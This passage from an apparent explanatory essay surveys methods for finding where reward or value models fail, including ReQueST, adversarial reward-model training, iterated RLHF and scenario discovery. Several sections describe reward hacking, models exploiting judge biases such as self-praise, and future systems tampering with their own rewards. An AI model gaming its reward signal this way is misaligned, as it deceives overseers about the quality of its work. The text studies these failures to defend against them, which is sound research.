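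As a rough illustration, suppose a language model has three units of effort to divide among accuracy, length and confidence, and the reward model adds up the square roots of the three amounts. The language model maximizes its reward by giving each one unit. If engineers remove length from the score, accuracy and confidence get 1.5 units each. Accuracy improves, but the model also becomes more confident, which is unintended. Lamparth and colleagues call this contaminated success. In their experiment, confidence rose but accuracy fell, which they call harmful bias substitution.

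Lamparth and colleagues also prove that testing on a fixed collection of responses can't show engineers whether they have removed a bias, moved it to another feature or overcorrected. All three can produce identical results on such a test, even if the engineers know the true quality of every response in it. The outcomes differ only in what the language model writes after training. They looked at 30 published attempts to remove biases and found that none reported enough evidence to show that it had succeeded.

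They recommend testing each correction by optimizing against the corrected reward model, starting from at least two different language models, and then reporting changes in correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). This list has the same weakness as a list of factors, because optimization pressure can shift to a feature nobody is tracking. An answer key would still reveal a drop in accuracy on trivia, but there is none for described futures, so people would have to judge the ones the optimizer chose.

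## Queries chosen by searching for failures

Most of the selection rules so far don't depend on what an optimizer would do with the finished value model. A team can instead run the optimizer on an unfinished model, see which future it picks, and ask people about that future. On the line of 21 candidates, after queries at 0 and 4, the value model scored the terrible outlier at position 20 as highly as the best futures. The outlier is then the highest-scoring position the team hasn't asked about, and one rating of −10 would correct the mistake.

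### Four kinds of query

Reddy and colleagues, who gave the trolley example, designed ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization) to get judgments of dangerous behaviour before any agent carries it out.

1. Train a generative model on recorded behaviour. The model can produce new behaviour and estimate how likely it is.
2. Search for four new behaviours, one of each kind in the table.
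3. Ask a person to label every step of each behaviour as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. Retrain the value model, an average of four neural networks, on all the labels so far.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the person is satisfied with the value model's predictions.

| Query | What the search maximizes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | Disagreement among the four networks | Settle what earlier labels left open |
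| Highest reward | Predicted reward | Catch behaviour that the value model overrates |
| Lowest reward | Predicted harm | Collect examples of unsafe states, which are rare in ordinary data |
| Novel | Distance in an embedding from behaviour that already has labels | Fill gaps while the networks' predictions are still poor |

The highest-reward query shows what the optimizer would do. The novel query is closest to the diversity methods, and Reddy and colleagues compare it to Sener and Savarese's core-set selection.

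To keep its queries realistic, ReQueST looks for the behaviour *τ* that maximizes

*J*(*τ*) + *λ* log *p*(*τ*)

Here *J* is the quantity from the table, *p* is the generative model's probability for that behaviour, and *λ* sets how much realism counts. If *λ* is 1, a behaviour that is a thousand times less likely than another needs a *J* at least 6.9 higher to rank above it. Realism has no effect when *λ* is 0, and the search returns only ordinary behaviour when *λ* is very large.

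### A digit reader, a trap and a racing car

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on three tasks with simulated users, programs that labelled behaviour according to a known reward function.

In the navigation task, an agent has to reach a goal on a flat map without entering a trap. It starts in the corner opposite the trap during training and in the trap's corner during the test. The two baselines drew queries only from behavior in the training environment. One used an agent that maximized the current value model, and the other used random movements. Neither baseline's value model identified any unsafe states, and their agents failed 75 percent of the time. ReQueST could generate queries about any point on the map. Its value model identified all the unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap.

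The early value model had been trained on neutral states on the way to the goal and good states at the goal, so it predicted that going further in the same direction would also be good. The first highest-reward queries therefore went to the far corner of the map, and the simulated user's labels corrected the prediction.

The first baseline also used queries about an optimizer's choices, but the optimizer ran only under familiar conditions. A team that tests its optimizer only on present-day problems could miss what the optimizer would do with more resources.

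To find out which queries mattered, Reddy and colleagues removed one kind at a time. They also varied *λ*.

| Task | How the test differs from training | What removing a query type did | Best weight on realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading handwritten digits | Digits 0 to 4 instead of 5 to 9 | Removing uncertain queries hurt. Removing novel ones hurt at first and helped later | Intermediate |
| Navigation | The agent starts near the trap | Only removing uncertain queries hurt | None |
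| Car racing | No difference | Removing lowest-reward queries hurt most | The highest possible |

No query type was the most useful on every task, and a team asking about futures would have little basis for guessing which one it needs. It would be safer to use all four and check which answers the value model predicted poorly.

The novel queries on digits show the risk of relying on distance. They were far from the labelled images in the embedding, but looked to people like grainy versions of the same few digits. They helped while labels were scarce but wasted labels afterwards. In car racing, the most novel behaviour was a car standing still, because the recordings mostly showed moving cars. A search for novel futures could similarly return a familiar society described in unusual language.

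When the test conditions matched the training conditions, ReQueST did no better than the baselines on digits and navigation, and sometimes did worse. A team that measures its value model on ordinary held-out queries might therefore conclude that searching for failures was a waste of money.

### Human judges and human explorers

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced the simulated users with paid contractors. Their agent had to collect three apples in a simulated 3D arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to supply data for the generative model. Contractors spent another 10 hours judging short clips, drawing a curve for each clip to show how well things were going at each moment. The first 500 clips showed random behaviour, and the next 200 showed behaviour with the highest or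 lowest predicted reward.

The resulting agent ate two apples on average. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning ate all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them mistakes contractors made while exploring. This is good evidence that people can judge behaviour from a generative model, but weaker evidence for the search itself, because none of the comparisons used another rule for choosing clips.

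A person can also search for failures. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) had someone drive a car inside a learned simulator of the racing game and deliberately leave the road at times. Five minutes of driving supplied all the clips they needed, whereas ReQueST's search took over three minutes of computing per clip, or about four hours for the 75 clips used for its best value model.

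The value model trained on the human driver's clips also earned more reward, although the evidence is weak (p = 0.06, with ten test drives per method). The human clips scored higher on a diversity measure based on determinants, like those in a DPP, at 25.64 against 14.38. That measure captures how much the scene changes within a clip, so it doesn't show that the clips differ from one another. On a two-dimensional map of the states, the human clips were spread more widely, but ReQueST reached a few regions the driver had missed. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest letting a person explore first and then running a few rounds of search.

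The equivalent for written futures would be to ask respondents to describe the worst future they can think of that still has 3-1-1-3's leisure, equality, privacy and long lives. Some would probably describe a society nobody can change.

*CRED* (2026) also searches over environments. An outer search picks an environment, and an inner search samples several reward functions that could still be true and generates behaviour for each. The person then compares two of these behaviours. After using the two-by-two matrix, a team faced a similar choice between a value model that penalized concentrated wealth and one that penalized joblessness. A search for disagreement would find the equal, private world without jobs, which the two models scored at 8 and 4, and one honest rating of that world would probably be enough to choose between them.

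### Texts that reward models overrate

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write responses that one reward model scores highly and a second scores very low. They paired each response with an ordinary one that the first reward model scored lower, and asked four people which was better. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which people disagreed with the first reward model, based on about 50 pairs per method.

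| Reward model | Trained search | Ordinary optimization, continued too long | Swapping in synonyms | What the trained search found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100 | 20 | 20 | High scores for repeating the question |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83 | 24 | 13 | High scores for long texts with gibberish in the middle |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79 | 18 | 18 | High scores for text without punctuation |

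Maximizing the score alone was a poor way to find errors because it often produced good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. Searching for a high score and a disagreement together was about four times as effective, which suggests combining ReQueST's highest-reward and uncertain queries into one.

Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of these pairs to the training data. Optimization against the new reward model kept improving responses for two to three times as many steps as before. But the new model scored 84.0 percent on a standard test and the old one 83.3, so the test scores barely reflected the improvement. Adding more than 1,000 pairs made the results worse, probably because the pairs were too alike. Diversity therefore still matters when searching for failures, and a team might run k-medoids on the failures before asking people about them.

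For training, Bukharin and colleagues assumed that the strange response was always the worse one, so they did not have to collect more human judgments. That assumption is reasonable for gibberish but would be a bad rule for futures. A future unlike anything in the pool could be wonderful, and a value model trained to reject the unfamiliar would rank the present above it.

### On-policy collection

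The same idea is common in training language models. A policy is the rule an agent follows, and on-policy collection means asking people about the current policy's output. A language model writes pairs of responses, people compare them, engineers use the comparisons to update the model, and the updated model writes the next batch.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a small language model. Each round collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. Most methods gained little after the third round, and slight exploitation of the value model remained after the fourth. Keeping the comparisons from every round worked much better than using only the latest ones. A plausible reason is that a value model trained only on the latest batch can lose the information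 that led the optimizer to leave the earlier region.

Kim and colleagues explain that new batches help because a better policy produces outcomes closer to the best ones, so its output covers them better and the next batch of answers is more informative. In their model, a fixed source of queries needs on the order of *C*/*ε*² comparisons, where *C* is the coverage coefficient, measured by features, and *ε* is the acceptable error in the policy's weights. Each batch drawn from the current policy needs only the larger of *C* and *R*²/*ε*², where *R* limits the size of the weights, and about log(*R*/*ε*) batches are enough.

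Suppose *C* is 1,000, *R* is 5 and *ε* is 0.1. Ignoring constants and some smaller factors, the fixed source needs 100,000 comparisons, while on-policy collection needs 10,000, in four batches of 2,500. The proof assumes that the features are the right ones and that the first batch is large enough to give the policy a good start.

Kim and colleagues also prove that two rounds are enough if half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed design that spreads queries over the features. This is the best theoretical argument here for splitting a budget between searching for failures and covering the features broadly. In experiments with language models, they tested on-policy collection and found steady gains over fixed data.

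However, coverage doesn't always improve during training. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study REINFORCE, a basic training method that changes a policy in small steps that raise its average reward. They construct a case in which the initial policy produces the best response at least one time in six. The average reward rises at every step, but the chance of the best response falls almost to zero, which they call coverage collapse.

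A small example shows how it starts. Suppose a policy chooses among three futures that score 1, 0.9 and 0, with probabilities of 15, 75 and 10 percent. REINFORCE changes each future's weight in proportion to its probability times the difference between its score and the average score of 0.825. The second-best future gains 0.056 in weight and the best gains 0.026, because the policy seldom picks the best one. After the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, the best future is slightly less likely than before, although the average score has gone up.

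A penalty for moving away from the initial policy doesn't solve this, because a penalty weak enough to let the policy improve much also lets it collapse. Huang and colleagues show that it helps to use a strong penalty but regularly reset its reference point to the latest policy.

Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that each update finds the best fit to the latest comparisons, whereas Huang and colleagues track the small steps in between. A team collecting judgments risks showing people thousands of decent futures from the optimizer and none of the best. Reserving some queries for the original candidate pool is an easy precaution.

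### Where plans fail

Planners use a similar method called scenario discovery, which Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert described in 2010. Analysts simulate a plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions and mark the runs in which it fails. They then use an algorithm to search for a few simple conditions that the failures share. One common algorithm starts with all the runs and repeatedly removes a small group with the highest or lowest values of one factor, choosing the group whose removal most increases the share of failures among the remaining runs.

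Suppose a government wants to keep paying pensions out of wages, and simulates this plan in the 81 configurations. The plan fails in all 18 configurations where almost nobody works and people live to 120 or longer. It also fails in six where half of adults work and lifespans have no limit, because wealth is too unequal for wages to pay for pensions.

| Description | Configurations | Failures among them | Share of all 24 failures |
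|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody works, and people live to 120 or longer | 18 | 18 | 75% |
| Half of adults work or fewer, and people live to 120 or longer | 36 | 24 | 100% |

The narrower description covers only failures, and the broader one covers all of them. Both identify work and lifespan as the factors to watch. A team drawing a two-by-two matrix has to choose its axes before it knows which factors matter, while scenario discovery produces the axes as output.

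The 18 configurations in the narrower description are still too many to write out as stories, so it makes sense to combine the search with the diversity-based selection used for morphological fields. Carlsen and colleagues did this in a single optimization in 2016. They applied it to infrastructure that has to withstand climate change in Africa's Volta, Orange and Zambezi river basins, and added the selection criteria one at a time to see how each changed the chosen scenarios.

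In the pension example, a planner might choose 3-1-1-2, 3-2-2-3 and 3-3-3-2. All three are failures, and they still include every level of wealth and privacy. Their pairwise distances add up to 8, compared with 12 for the most diverse sets in the full field, so restricting the choice to failures reduces diversity by a third.

A simulation can calculate that a pension fund runs out of money, but not that people would hate living in some future. To use scenario discovery on a value model, a team could count a configuration as a failure when people's ratings differ from the model's predicted score by more than, say, 3 points. The algorithm would then describe the failures in terms of named factors, which are easier to act on than a cluster of points in an embedding.

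### What a search can miss

A search can only find failures that its generator can express. ReQueST's success on digits depended on a generative model that Reddy and colleagues had trained on all ten digits. The value model started with labels for only 5 to 9, but the search could still produce a zero and ask about it. With a generative model trained only on 5 to 9, it might never have done so. Similarly, if the generator is a language model that nearly always writes about societies that can reform themselves, even a thorough search may never return one that can't.

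Generators can sometimes compensate for gaps in their data. When Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording in which a contractor fell off the edge and repeated the whole process, the agent was about as safe as before, because people could still see the agent approaching the edge and mark that as bad. This works only if the danger is visible beforehand. They contrast it with a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where nothing looks wrong until the robot lets go. Permanence may be more like the cup example, since a society that nobody can change may look like any other until somebody tries to change it.

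This approach also assumes that people can recognize a failure when they see it. Rahtz and colleagues accept this assumption for current tasks but expect it to weaken, because a future system might tamper with its own rewards in ways that people can't detect. Reddy and colleagues also doubt that people can recognize failures in long-term decisions, such as how to manage a public transport system. They suggest giving respondents AI assistance with complex judgments, which helps only if the assistants are reliable.

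Searches that rely on disagreement between reward models can't find a response that every model overrates. Bukharin and colleagues stopped after two rounds because their method no longer found errors, but it would miss errors of this kind. If all the value models learned from the same respondents, who all pictured a reversible society, the models will also agree about the permanent version, and the search won't flag it.

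Finally, a stronger optimizer may find failures that the search missed. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately biased an automated judge, for example toward self-praise or a particular tone. In two of eight settings, the language model being trained did not exploit the bias. The researchers suspect that it rarely produced the rewarded behaviour by chance and would have needed many more training steps to discover it. A team that inspected only the trained model's output would have missed the judge's bias in those two settings.

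For this reason, the search should use a stronger optimizer than the one the team plans to deploy. In the earlier example of a narrow spike, ten draws from an optimizer of power 50 would almost certainly miss the spike, while ten draws from one of power 100 would include it 86 percent of the time. The people judging those ten futures would then find the error before it did any harm.

### Finding omitted dimensions

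The futures the optimizer ranks highest are a good place to look for omitted dimensions, because optimization can drive an omitted attribute to its minimum, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. An attribute that doesn't stand out in ordinary queries may be obvious in the optimizer's final choice, but respondents can notice it only if the description mentions it. A team should therefore have someone describe the top-ranked futures in detail, including who holds power and what happens to people who object.

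The simplest way to learn what respondents notice is to ask them to explain their answers in their own words. If 5 percent of people would mention being unable to change their minds later, a team that collects 60 explanations has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one mention. If only 1 percent would, the team needs about 300 explanations for the same chance. Collecting that many is affordable, but somebody has to read them with an open mind, because an explanation that fits none of the existing factors is easy to dismiss as noise.

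In a related experiment with the racing game, Kazantzidis and colleagues asked people for a reason along with each preference and gave preferences based on safety more weight in training. Giving a reason added about half a second to an answer that took seven seconds. The resulting agent drove on the grass significantly less than agents trained on preferences alone, although it earned less reward. However, people chose their reasons from a fixed menu that grouped all reasons unrelated to safety under one default option. The experiment shows that reasons can be useful and quick to collect, but a fixed menu can't reveal a dimension that its designers left out.

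A second team can also list the factors that matter without seeing the first team's list. The overlap between the lists then gives an estimate of the total number of factors, much as ecologists estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. If the first team lists 12 factors, the second lists 10, and 6 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The two lists contain 16 different factors, so about four are still missing. The calculation assumes that the teams think independently. People from similar backgrounds will tend to think of the same factors and overlook the same ones, which makes the estimate too low. Recruiting the second team from another country or profession would help.

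Software can also look for features that nobody listed. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for 50 pairs of responses that a reward model had scored, and condensed them into six patterns that an optimizer might exploit. Training on examples designed to counter such patterns made three reward models more resistant to superficial cues.

*UNMASK* (2026) looks for simple features of a text that predict which of two responses is preferred. On the RewardBench 2 benchmark, it rediscovered known biases, such as a preference for apologetic refusals, without being told what to look for. On one of the benchmark's six parts, it tested 95 candidate features and found nothing. That part may contain no such bias, or the bias may involve a feature the software can't express. Similarly, a team that tests its futures for missing factors and finds none can't tell from that result alone whether nothing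 is missing or the test couldn't express what is.

Finding the missing dimension is not enough to repair the value model. Suppose, as before, that 100 answers about 3-1-1-3 average 8.3 because most respondents pictured the reversible version. A search then finds the permanent version, and 100 more people rate it 2. If the value model still has no input for reversibility, it averages all 200 answers and gives both versions 5.15. That score underrates the reversible version, which people would love, and the optimizer will probably switch to another configuration whose permanent version nobody has rated. The team has to add reversibility as a factor, find out which version the first 100 respondents had in mind, and ask again about the other configurations the optimizer might choose.
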